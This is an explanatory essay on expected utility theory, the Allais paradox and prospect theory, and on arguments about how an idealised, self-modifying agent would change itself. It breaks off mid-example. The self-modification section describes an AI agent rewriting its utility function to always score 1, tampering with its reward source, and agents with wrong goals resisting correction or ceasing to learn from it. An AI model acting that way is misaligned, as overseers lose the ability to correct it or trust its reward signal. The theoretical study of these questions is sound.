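# Human irrationality and the limits of applying expected-utility models to people

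## What expected utility theory requires of a chooser

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a consistent person would choose among options whose results are uncertain. The person assigns each possible outcome a number for how much they want it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of this rule in 1738. The modern theory dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses in line with the rule, even without knowing it.

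People often don't choose as expected utility theory requires. Since the early 1950s, economists and psychologists have recorded choices that the theory cannot reproduce, and many of these depart from it in a consistent direction, unlike random mistakes. Yet the theory remains a common standard for good choices, which leaves an awkward problem for people who want to choose better.

### Lotteries, preferences and utilities

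In expected utility theory, a lottery is any set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A raffle ticket and a surgical operation are both lotteries, and so is a guaranteed $50, which has one outcome with probability 1. A person prefers one lottery to another if they judge it more desirable. Many economists instead use "preference" to mean the choice itself. The two meanings conflict when someone chooses an option they think is worse.

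A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the utility function. An expected-utility maximiser is a chooser whose preferences fit this formula for some u.

Suppose someone can have $50 for sure or toss a coin for $100 or nothing, and their utility for a sum of money is its square root. The sure $50 has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. So the person takes the $50, even though the toss also pays $50 on average, and would give up the toss for any sure sum above $25, since √25 = 5. Economists usually model caution about money this way, by assuming that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before.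 In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds the model a little odd, because someone who loves the thrill of gambling might still get less utility from each extra dollar, and someone who values every dollar equally might still avoid risk.

Utilities come from comparisons between lotteries. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), imagine a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller finds a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must then be 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so we could instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. But the relative sizes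 of the gaps must stay the same. Squaring every utility in the coin-toss example would keep all the sure sums in the same order, but it would change 7.07 against 5 into 50 against 50, and the utilities would no longer reflect the person's caution.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Modern textbooks derive the formula from four conditions on preferences, which they call axioms. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list looked different. As Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out, it did not contain the last of the four, independence, which other writers drew out in the years after the war.)

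Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one or finds them equally good. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. But for an economist who equates preference with choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose always ends up doing something.

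Transitivity means that a chooser who considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also considers A at least as good as C.

Continuity requires that, given a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one. This rules out treating any outcome as so terrible that not even the smallest chance of it is worth running. Many people balk at this and say they would refuse any risk of death, however small, for $10. Yet they would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

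The independence axiom has caused the most trouble. It requires that if a person likes A at least as much as B, mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change the ranking. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss that gives tea on heads and water on tails to one that gives coffee on heads and water on tails. Both tosses give water on tails, so only the drink on heads should affect the choice.

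By the theorem, a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always ranks the lottery with the higher expected utility higher. This function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. The proof also needs a less conspicuous assumption, that a lottery whose prizes are further lottery tickets is equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. This assumption is mathematically convenient but psychologically demanding, and Mongin remarks that it forces "identifications that agents may not be able or willing to make". In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for cases in which nobody supplies the probabilities, as when a mountaineer has to judge the weather. Under his axioms, a person's preferences determine degrees of belief as well as utilities.

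It is easy to read too much into these results. They do not show that a consistent chooser calculates anything. According to the *Decision Theory* article on Encyclopedia.com, the theory is a way of assessing what a decision procedure produces, and rational people need only act as if they were maximising. Habit or a good adviser might lead to the very same choices. (Some theorists go further and hold that people really do carry degrees of belief and desire in their heads, but the theorem gives no support to that.)

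Utility represents a person's preferences, not the pleasure they expect. A parent may prefer one bequest to another, and so assign it a higher utility, while expecting to feel nothing when it takes effect. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, regrets that the 1954 English translation rendered Bernoulli's *emolumentum* as "utility", which suggests pleasure drawn from wealth. Because utilities do not measure pleasure, they also cannot be compared between people. Two travellers may both assign Bangkok a utility of 0.75, even though one dreams of visiting Cardiff and the other prefers Cardiff only because the alternatives are worse.

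### Why break-even matters: the money pump

One old argument for satisfying the axioms is that people who break them can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the chooser but together are certain to lose them money.

Schwarz works through a small example. You prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. You start with C. I offer you B in exchange for C and a penny. You prefer B, so you accept. Next I offer A for B and a penny, then C for A and a penny, and you accept both times. You now have C again but are three pence poorer, and I can repeat the trades as long as your preferences stay the same.

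The argument as stated works only against someone who doesn't look ahead. If you know all three offers in advance, you can reason backwards. At the last offer you would swap A for C, because you prefer C. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with C and three pence poorer, so you would rather stop at B. You then have B for a penny, which you prefer to the C you started with, so you have lost nothing by your own preferences.

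Schwarz repairs the pump by changing the order of the offers. You start with A. You may pay a penny now to keep it and end the game, or go on. If you go on, you may take B or go on again to a final choice between C and A. At that last step you would choose C over A. You foresee this, so you would take B at the step before, since you prefer B to C. You therefore pay the penny at the start, because you prefer A to B even at that price. You could have had A for nothing by going on twice and then choosing it. This time your foresight leads you to pay instead of protecting you. Philosophers still dispute whether arguments of this kind can show that a chooser must obey all four axioms.

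### The Allais paradox

Most people who noticed a cycle like this in their own preferences would probably want to fix it. But many people are happy to defend the choices that violate independence in the best-known example.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the example in 1952. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and two separate choices about what the tickets pay:

| Choice | Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
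|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First | Risky | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second | Safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second | Riskier | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

In the first choice many people take the certain million. In the second, where they will most likely get nothing whatever they do, they go for the five million, since a 10% chance hardly differs from an 11% chance. Each choice seems sensible alone. Now write out what the pair implies. Preferring the certain million means that

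u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M) + 0.01u(0)

and taking 0.89u(1M) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the riskier option in the second choice means that

0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0)

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M).

This inequality is the reverse of the first, so no utilities for the three prizes can satisfy both, however cautious the person is. The table shows why independence is the axiom at issue. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, and without that column the two choices are identical.

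In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of 29 subjects showed the Allais pattern. But Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are huge and imaginary, or when the middle prize is close to the top one. In other designs it can reverse. Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk with 236 subjects and the original, very large prizes. In it, 43.6% made the Allais choices, 6.8% made the opposite inconsistent pair, and 49.6% were consistent. Random errors should produce the two inconsistent patterns about equally often, so the imbalance points to something systematic. With small sums, though, the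 violations can nearly disappear. In one laboratory study, only 6 of 74 students playing for low real stakes chose inconsistently in either direction.

None of this changes the algebra, but it does mean that "people violate independence" is shorthand for "many people violate it, with some lotteries and some ways of presenting them".

### Can any behaviour be made to fit?

The contradiction can be avoided by treating "nothing" as a different outcome in each choice, though the same method might reconcile far too many other choices with the theory. The algebra assumes that the two outcomes are the same. But someone who draws ticket 1 in the first choice has given up a certain million and may never forgive themselves, whereas in the second choice they were probably going to get nothing anyway. The first outcome can therefore be called "nothing, with bitter regret" and given its own utility. Let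 ordinary nothing be 0, a million 1, five million 1.2 and regretful nothing −2. The risky option in the first choice then comes to 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, just below the certain million's 1. In the second choice, the riskier option still comes out ahead, by 0.12 to 0.11, so the Allais chooser maximises expected utility in both choices.

Sometimes outcomes plainly need a fuller description. Schwarz borrows a case from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children and would rather toss a coin than choose either child herself. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", expected utility theory cannot represent her preference, because the expected utility of the toss is an average of the two outcomes' utilities and cannot exceed both. But she cares about fairness, so to her "Ben gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets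 it because I chose him".

If we can redescribe desires and outcomes without limit, however, the theory is empty. Any behaviour maximises expected utility if we credit the person with a desire to behave in just that way. Even the victim of a money pump maximises expected utility if A-when-B-was-available counts as a different outcome from A-when-C-was-available. The claim that people maximise expected utility would then exclude no behaviour, and advising them to do so would give them no reason to change what they do.

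Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe two responses. One is to restrict the descriptions, either by requiring a reasonably simple account of the person's attitudes as a whole or by ruling that some differences between outcomes are unreasonable to care about. The other is to accept that the theory is empty and use it to organise what we know about someone's beliefs and desires, rather than as a standard they could fail to meet. Schwarz leans towards something like the second, and points out that the theory still has testable consequences once we have independent evidence of what people want, such as evidence that players at a world chess tournament want to win. But if "no coin was tossed" is part of an outcome, it is logically impossible for a coin toss to lead to that outcome, and the method of measuring utilities by comparing lotteries breaks down.

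Whether people's choices violate expected utility theory always depends on how the outcomes are described. Experimenters who report a violation have usually described the outcomes as sums of money, and anyone who wants to defend the subjects may start by disputing that description.

### Other departures, and prospect theory

Allais also suggested the common ratio effect, in which people who prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 often switch when both chances are cut to a quarter of their size, taking a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. In preference reversal, people choose a likely modest prize over an unlikely large one, but then put a higher price on the unlikely one. Framing effects occur when a change of wording alone, such as lives saved instead of lives lost, changes people's choices between the same options. Present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate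 rewards, differs from these departures because it concerns time and can arise without risk.

The best-known attempt to describe such choices is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It keeps the general shape of the expected utility formula and replaces both of its ingredients:

V = w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂) + …

The value function v applies to gains and losses measured from a reference point, such as what the person has now, whereas expected utility theorists usually work with total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) summarise v as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. So a person may prefer a sure $450 to an even chance of $1,000, yet accept an even chance of losing $1,100 to avoid a sure loss of $500. The steeper slope for losses explains why many people turn down a coin toss that would win or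 lose them the same amount.

The weighting function w replaces the probabilities. People typically overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with a jump in weight as a chance becomes a certainty. This is enough to produce the Allais choices. If v(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, preferring the certain million implies that (1 − w(0.89))v(1M) is greater than w(0.10)v(5M), and the second choice implies that w(0.10)v(5M) is greater than w(0.11)v(1M). Both hold only if w(0.89) + w(0.11) is less than 1. Decision weights can meet this condition because they need not add up to 1, but an expected-utility maximiser can't make both choices because the true probabilities, 0.89 and 0.11, do add up to 1.

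### Three uses of one theory

People use expected utility theory for three different purposes, and evidence against one use need not count against the others. Prospect theory competes with it as a description of what people do, but that leaves open whether the two theories compete in any other way.

Economists have often used expected utility theory to describe and predict people's choices. The Allais experiments challenge that use but don't always rule it out. People who violate the axioms when choosing between hypothetical prizes of millions may still follow them closely enough when buying groceries for the theory's predictions to be useful.

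Philosophers more often use the theory to state an ideal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, R. A. Briggs treats it as an account of how people should decide, not how they do. A survey of careless choosers wouldn't refute independence as an ideal, just as mistakes in sums don't refute arithmetic. Allais knew this, and Mongin shows from the record of a 1952 conference in Paris that he was arguing about "the rational man" and not "the real man". He claimed that prudent people who fully understand probability would make his two choices on purpose. Later economists mostly read the paradox as an experimental refutation and forgot the original challenge.

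The third use is advice, which does not follow from the second because good advice depends on what a person can work out and what they will do next. In chess, the ideal move is one from which a perfect player could force the best result. Telling a beginner to play that move is useless, because they cannot find it and would not know how to follow it up if they did. "Don't leave your queen undefended" is much better advice, even though it is a worse theory of perfect play.

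The difference between what an ideal chooser would do and what a person should be advised to do grows when the choice is about oneself. A body of argument, some of it about artificial agents, concerns what a chooser with settled preferences, no errors and full foresight would do if it could alter its own workings. The usual conclusions are that it would remove its inconsistencies, keep its goals and bind its later choices. People also try to improve themselves, but they start from preferences that shift with the wording of a question. It remains to be explained why people depart from the theory as they do, and how far conclusions about an ideal agent apply to them.

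## What an idealised agent does when it can change itself

Decision theorists usually treat the agent as fixed and ask only which option it should choose. In arguments about an idealised agent, which has settled preferences and full foresight and makes no errors, the options also include self-modification, meaning any deliberate change the agent makes to its own goals, beliefs or way of choosing.

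Two of the usual conclusions are that the agent keeps its goals and that it binds its later choices. These seem to conflict, because an agent can bind itself by changing what it wants.

### Removing inconsistencies

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that an idealised agent would remove its inconsistencies and so become an expected-utility maximiser. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to improve themselves converge on the kind of agent von Neumann described, however they start out. He was writing about artificial intelligence, and thought expected-utility theory described people poorly.

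Von Neumann's theorem begins with axioms, and a machine that engineers built piecemeal has no obvious reason to obey them. So in a talk from the same year, the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro argues from wasted resources instead. Whatever an agent wants to do, it needs space, time, matter and energy. A vulnerability is anything about the agent that uses these up with no benefit by its own standards. For example, someone with circular preferences among three cities would burn fuel driving from one to the next and end up where they started, losing resources as in a money pump even though no trader is exploiting them.

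Other vulnerabilities involve chance. A bookmaker may be able to offer an inconsistent agent several bets, each of which it accepts, that together lose it money whatever the outcome. Omohundro relies on a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities of either kind must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. A self-improving agent has a reason to remove each vulnerability it finds, so it should eventually become one.

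For self-improvement to work, the agent has to look for losses before they happen. Omohundro explains human irrationality by arguing that competitors exploit only the weaknesses they have discovered and evolution corrects only the errors that come up. An agent that can inspect its own design can also fix weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

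In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro adds that the agent will do this "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". This condition matters because a repair can cost more than it saves. The victim of the penny-a-trade money pump loses three pence a round, so if fixing their preferences cost £100, they would need to avoid more than 3,333 rounds to recover the money. A simple rule against buying back what they have just sold would stop most of the loss at almost no cost.

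The theorem also requires completeness. Omohundro defends this requirement in a talk published alongside the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that the agent may someday have to choose between any two outcomes. This again treats choosing an option as the same as preferring it. The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the full argument from exploitation in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and concludes that it fails, though in a way that still helps with modelling advanced AI.

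### An agent that aims for the middle

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a class of agents that have no general reason to become ordinary expected-utility maximisers. Each agent has a utility function U and maximises f(E(U)) rather than E(U) itself, where E(U) is the expected value of U and f is non-monotonic, meaning that it rises in some places and falls in others. A designer might want such an agent because the plan with the highest expected utility may have dangerous side effects that nobody foresaw.

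Suppose three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and an agent is satisfied only if its expected utility lies strictly between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. It can plan ahead by deciding what to take from each of the three possible pairs, which gives eight plans. One plan takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These choices are circular, and their average is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within the agent's range. The reverse circle also averages 5. The other six plans average 1.67, 3.33, 6.67 or 8.33, all outside the range. So the only fixed plans that satisfy this agent violate transitivity.

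The agent violates independence too. It finds a sure 0 and a sure 10 equally bad, but a coin toss between them has an expected utility of 5, which the agent considers ideal. For an expected-utility maximiser, a mixture of two equally good lotteries can't be better than both.

Armstrong contrasts this agent with a satisficer, which aims for at least a certain level of expected utility. A satisficer can turn itself into a maximiser and still meet its target, because the highest expected utility will meet the target if any plan can. Armstrong's agent would overshoot its target if it became a maximiser.

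But the agent may still change itself. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, it can wait to see which action disappears, then take the 5 if it is available and toss a coin if it isn't. With utilities of 0, 4 and 11, waiting is risky because the agent may be left with 0 and 4, and then its expected utility can't exceed 4. It would do better to commit to the circular plan in advance. Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" in the discussion below the post. The example therefore counts against the claim that self-modification ends in an ordinary maximiser, but it gives no reason to think that agents won't modify themselves.

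### Keeping the same goals

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a short version of the argument for goal preservation. An agent that cares only about making paperclips considers caring about thumbtacks instead. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two futures by the number of paperclips in each. It will make more paperclips if it goes on wanting them, so it doesn't switch.

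More generally, let u be the agent's present utility function and v a proposed replacement. By definition, no plan scores higher on u than the plan that is best for u, so the plan that is best for v can at most tie with it. An agent that already had v would refuse to change to u for the same reason, so the argument applies to any goals the agent has, good or bad.

Omohundro illustrates the point with a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. They can imagine a future self who is an addict, blissfully happy by the addict's own standards. But they are deciding by their present standards, and by those it would be a terrible life.

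Omohundro mentions some exceptions in the 2008 talk. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, or take up so much storage that the agent would benefit from deleting the parts it never uses. An agent might also add a desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, so that they leave it alone. Omohundro later adds that a very poor agent might take a marketer's money in return for wanting to promote the marketer's products, and that a defeated agent might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In the cases of revenge, poverty and defeat, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its old ones.

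### Three ways to value the future

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically what happens if it doesn't.

In their models the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent's utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less. Each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total is

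1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

or 10 if γ is 0.9. A policy is a complete rule for choosing, which gives an action for every possible history.

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving every action two parts, one of which affects the world. In the policy modification model, the other part selects the policy that will choose at the next step. In the utility modification model, it selects the next utility function, and the agent's later self then does whatever is best according to that function. An agent leaves itself unchanged by selecting the policy or function it already has. The models deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any change at any time, because if an agent with this much freedom doesn't damage its goals, one with less won't either.

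The agent also needs a way to work out how good each action is, including the part that changes itself. The three ways that Everitt and colleagues compare differ in whose utility function scores later steps and in whose policy the agent expects to follow:

| Way of valuing | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy the agent expects to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future (the result is the same) |
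| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then |

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and at first its utility is that reward. Then it discovers a bug. If it types a certain command instead of a move, its utility function changes to one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board.

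For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and that, from the next move on, the agent can expect an average reward of 0.6 a step if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops caring. The discounted rewards then add up to 6 if it leaves itself unchanged and 1 if it types the command.

A hedonistic agent types the command because it scores the future with the utility function it will have by then, which gives a total of 10 for typing it and 6 for not. By Theorem 14, always switching to the constant function is an optimal policy for any hedonistic agent. The agent then scores 1 at every step, whatever it does in the world, and the total of 1/(1 − γ) is the most any policy can achieve.

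An ignorant agent could wreck itself by accident, because it sees no difference between typing the command and leaving itself alone. It predicts that its present policy will go on trying to win, and it scores the result by the rewards, so it gets 6 in both cases. According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent values two policies equally if they act on the world in the same way and differ only in one self-modification. The proof shows that the modification has no effect on the calculation, because neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the environment depend on modifications, and the agent predicts its later actions using the old policy.

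A realistic agent refuses. It knows that its future self would stop trying, and it scores that future by the rewards it cares about now, so it compares 1 with 6. By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent is choosing optimally and considers a successor policy that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting this successor would give it a lower expected total than keeping its original policy, and an agent choosing optimally won't do that. Any successor it does adopt must therefore also choose optimally, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

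The theorem allows harmless changes, such as rewriting a program to run faster without changing what it does. It covers only the situations the agent actually gets into. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that a realistic agent does well by its original goals, since they define such an agent as one that values doing so. The theorem is more useful for showing what goal preservation depends on. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions: the agent must judge modelled futures by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how a change to itself will affect its later policy, and its reward function must not favour the change. Many ordinary learning programs fail at least one of these.

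Goal preservation can also be unwelcome. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with the wrong goals will resist correction, and that an agent that is supposed to learn what to value may change itself so that it no longer learns. The theorem also doesn't stop the chess player from tampering with the chess program so that it always sends a reward of 1. But an agent doesn't have to defend its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for rewriting a goal so that, under certain conditions, an agent can pursue it about as well as before and still accept updates to it.

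### Parfit's hitchhiker

Everitt and colleagues also assume that what the agent receives from the environment doesn't depend on its changes to itself, so nobody can see what the agent has become and treat it differently. If somebody can, the agent may benefit from changing itself.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A motorist's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver is a stranger. The motorist promises the stranger a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. But the motorist can't lie convincingly and never does anything they believe will be worse for themselves. Paying will be worse for them once they are home, so they know they won't do it. The stranger can tell that they won't pay and leaves them there.

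Parfit argues that the motorist can't just decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get them home, because people can't decide to do what they know they won't do.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) raises the stakes and adds numbers. Now the traveller is dying. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Assume the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises. A traveller who will really pay can then expect to lose

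0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

while one who won't pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The driver hardly needs any skill for this to hold. With these stakes, the traveller who will pay does better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

But once the traveller reaches the city, keeping the $1,000 seems better than paying under both of the main decision theories. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would bring about, and paying can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had done them, and someone already in the city who learned that they had paid would learn only that they were $1,000 poorer. Followers of either theory who know themselves well can't honestly promise to pay, so they are left to die.

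The obvious remedy is for the agent to become trustworthy before the driver arrives. Parfit thinks a self-interested person who could do this would be irrational not to, even though keeping the promise will be irrational when the time comes. He sees no contradiction, because the self-interest theory gives people one aim, that their lives go as well as possible, and being rational is not a further aim.

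*Functional Decision Theory* argues instead that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if it advises people to stop using it as soon as they can. It proposes that agents ask what would follow if their method of deciding gave a different answer, including what anyone who had predicted that answer would have done. A traveller who decides this way pays in the city and doesn't need to bind themselves in the desert. Some causal decision theorists accept that their theory recommends its own replacement and see nothing wrong with that. They and Parfit can say that having a profitable disposition is different from acting rationally. Both sides agree that an agent in the desert should become one that pays, if it can.

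However, a causal agent that rewrites itself doesn't become a functional one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other program cooperates, a causal agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. So it defects, its twin does the same, and each gets 1. A programmer who writes the code before anyone copies it should make it cooperate, but by causal reasoning, one who can alter a single copy afterwards does better to make it defect. Likewise, a causal agent has a reason to become trustworthy for drivers who haven't yet read it, but not for those who already have.

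An agent can also protect itself from threats by binding itself to refuse them. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays. But releasing the virus is risky, and the blackmailer does it only if sure of being paid, so an agent known to refuse would never face the threat.

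An agent can also bind itself by changing its goals, for instance by coming to dislike breaking its word. Miller and colleagues say this makes sense when the agent expects the change to serve its old goals, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly see. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change. Most of the apparent conflict with goal preservation disappears, because the change serves the old goals and the new goals give the agent a reason not to change back later. But Miller and colleagues note that if others know an agent can rewrite itself, they will put less trust in its concern for its reputation, because it could break a promise and then visibly make itself honest again.

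### What the arguments assume

These arguments assume an agent that has settled goals and knows what they are. Everitt and colleagues, for example, give their agent a utility function from the start. An agent with circular preferences doesn't have one. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal leaves a different option ranked first. All three stop the losses, so the agent can't choose between them on that basis. It can't rely on its current preferences either, because those are what it needs to repair.

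The agent must also foresee how a change will affect it. Everitt and colleagues assume that it knows how each action will modify it, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues showing that changes that improve an agent's performance can also damage its ability to learn later. An agent that considered only the improvement would approve such a change and might then be unable to learn from correction.

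In the models, self-modification is exact and has no cost. The agent names a new policy and has it at the next step. Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, instead assumes a cost when it claims that rational systems keep their utility functions. Such a cost gives an agent another reason to leave its goals alone, but also a reason to tolerate small inconsistencies. Parfit lists ways for people to change their motives, including forming habits, moving house, reading certain books and having children. These methods are slow and imprecise.

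Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent chooses without error at every step. The agent uses each policy to choose the next one, so a mistake can affect later policies. According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), imperfect choice can make an agent's goals drift exponentially far from the original ones.

Finally, a single agent makes the change, lives with it and has the power to make it last. The traveller has the same goals at the cash machine as in the desert, and differs only in having already had the ride. Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a system often comes from conflict between individually rational parts. If a chooser is like that, removing an inconsistency may benefit one part at the expense of another, which then has a reason to undo the change.

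## The view that human irrationality is error left by evolution

The simplest explanation for people's departures from expected utility theory is that they make mistakes. Natural selection produced minds that worked well enough for early humans, and faults that did little harm then are still there. If so, the theory is as good a standard for people as for an idealised agent. Someone with circular preferences has the same reason to get rid of them as a self-improving machine does. The only difference is that the person can't inspect and rewrite their own brain.

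### Savage corrects himself

Savage's testimony is unusually good support for this view because he made the Allais choices himself. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he reports that he immediately preferred the certain prize in the first choice and the riskier option in the second, and that he still felt drawn to both answers. He then wrote the options out as prizes on 100 numbered tickets, set aside tickets 12 to 100, and asked himself what he would want if one of the first eleven came up. In both choices, he would then have a sure prize on one side and ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large on the other. He wanted the sure prize, so he kept his first answer, reversed his second, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

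Savage saw that calling a preference a mistake sounds odd, since it is hard to see how a taste could be wrong. He replied with a story about a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. He has made a mistake by his own standards, because he doesn't think a radio is worth $93.85.

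The evolutionary explanation fits the Allais choices only if the chooser agrees that tickets 12 to 100 don't matter, which Allais denied. Someone who values certainty for its own sake has a reason to look at all 100 tickets, because whether an option is certain depends on all of them. Savage's change of mind shows that a careful person can come to see the pattern as a mistake, but experiments are needed to find out whether most people would.

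### Choices that nobody defends

Kahneman and Tversky supplied much of the evidence for error through their work in what psychologists call the heuristics-and-biases programme. From the early 1970s they argued that people judge and choose by shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work but fail in predictable ways. They compared these failures to optical illusions. For example, people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which works well on most days but makes hills seem too far away in haze.

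In an experiment that they published in 1981, they asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. In all, 73% chose the sure gain with the gamble on losses, while only 3% chose the other two options. But adding up the results shows what each pair amounts to:

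| Pair of options | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and gamble on the loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain and sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

The pair that most people chose is $10 worse whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them picked the better pair.

This is much stronger evidence of error than the Allais choices, even though the money was imaginary. We don't need a disputed axiom to see that $250 is better than $240. Regret doesn't obviously justify the choice either, since the better pair leaves the chooser ahead in both cases. But the error here is failing to combine two decisions, and someone who combined them perfectly could still make the Allais choices, so this example doesn't show that the others are errors.

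### A price for the Allais choices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, tried to show that the Allais choices also cost the chooser money. He changed the prizes to simplify the arithmetic. In the first choice, option A is $24,000 for certain and option B is a 33/34 chance of $27,000. In the second, A is a 34% chance of $24,000 and B is a 33% chance of $27,000. The second choice is equivalent to a 34% chance of facing the first. Many people take A in the first and B in the second.

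Now suppose that someone will roll a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game continues only if it shows 34 or less. If the game continues, a switch determines at 12:05 whether the player gets A or B from the first choice. The switch starts at A. Before noon the player faces the second choice, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 12, the player faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, so they have spent two pence and the switch is where it started.

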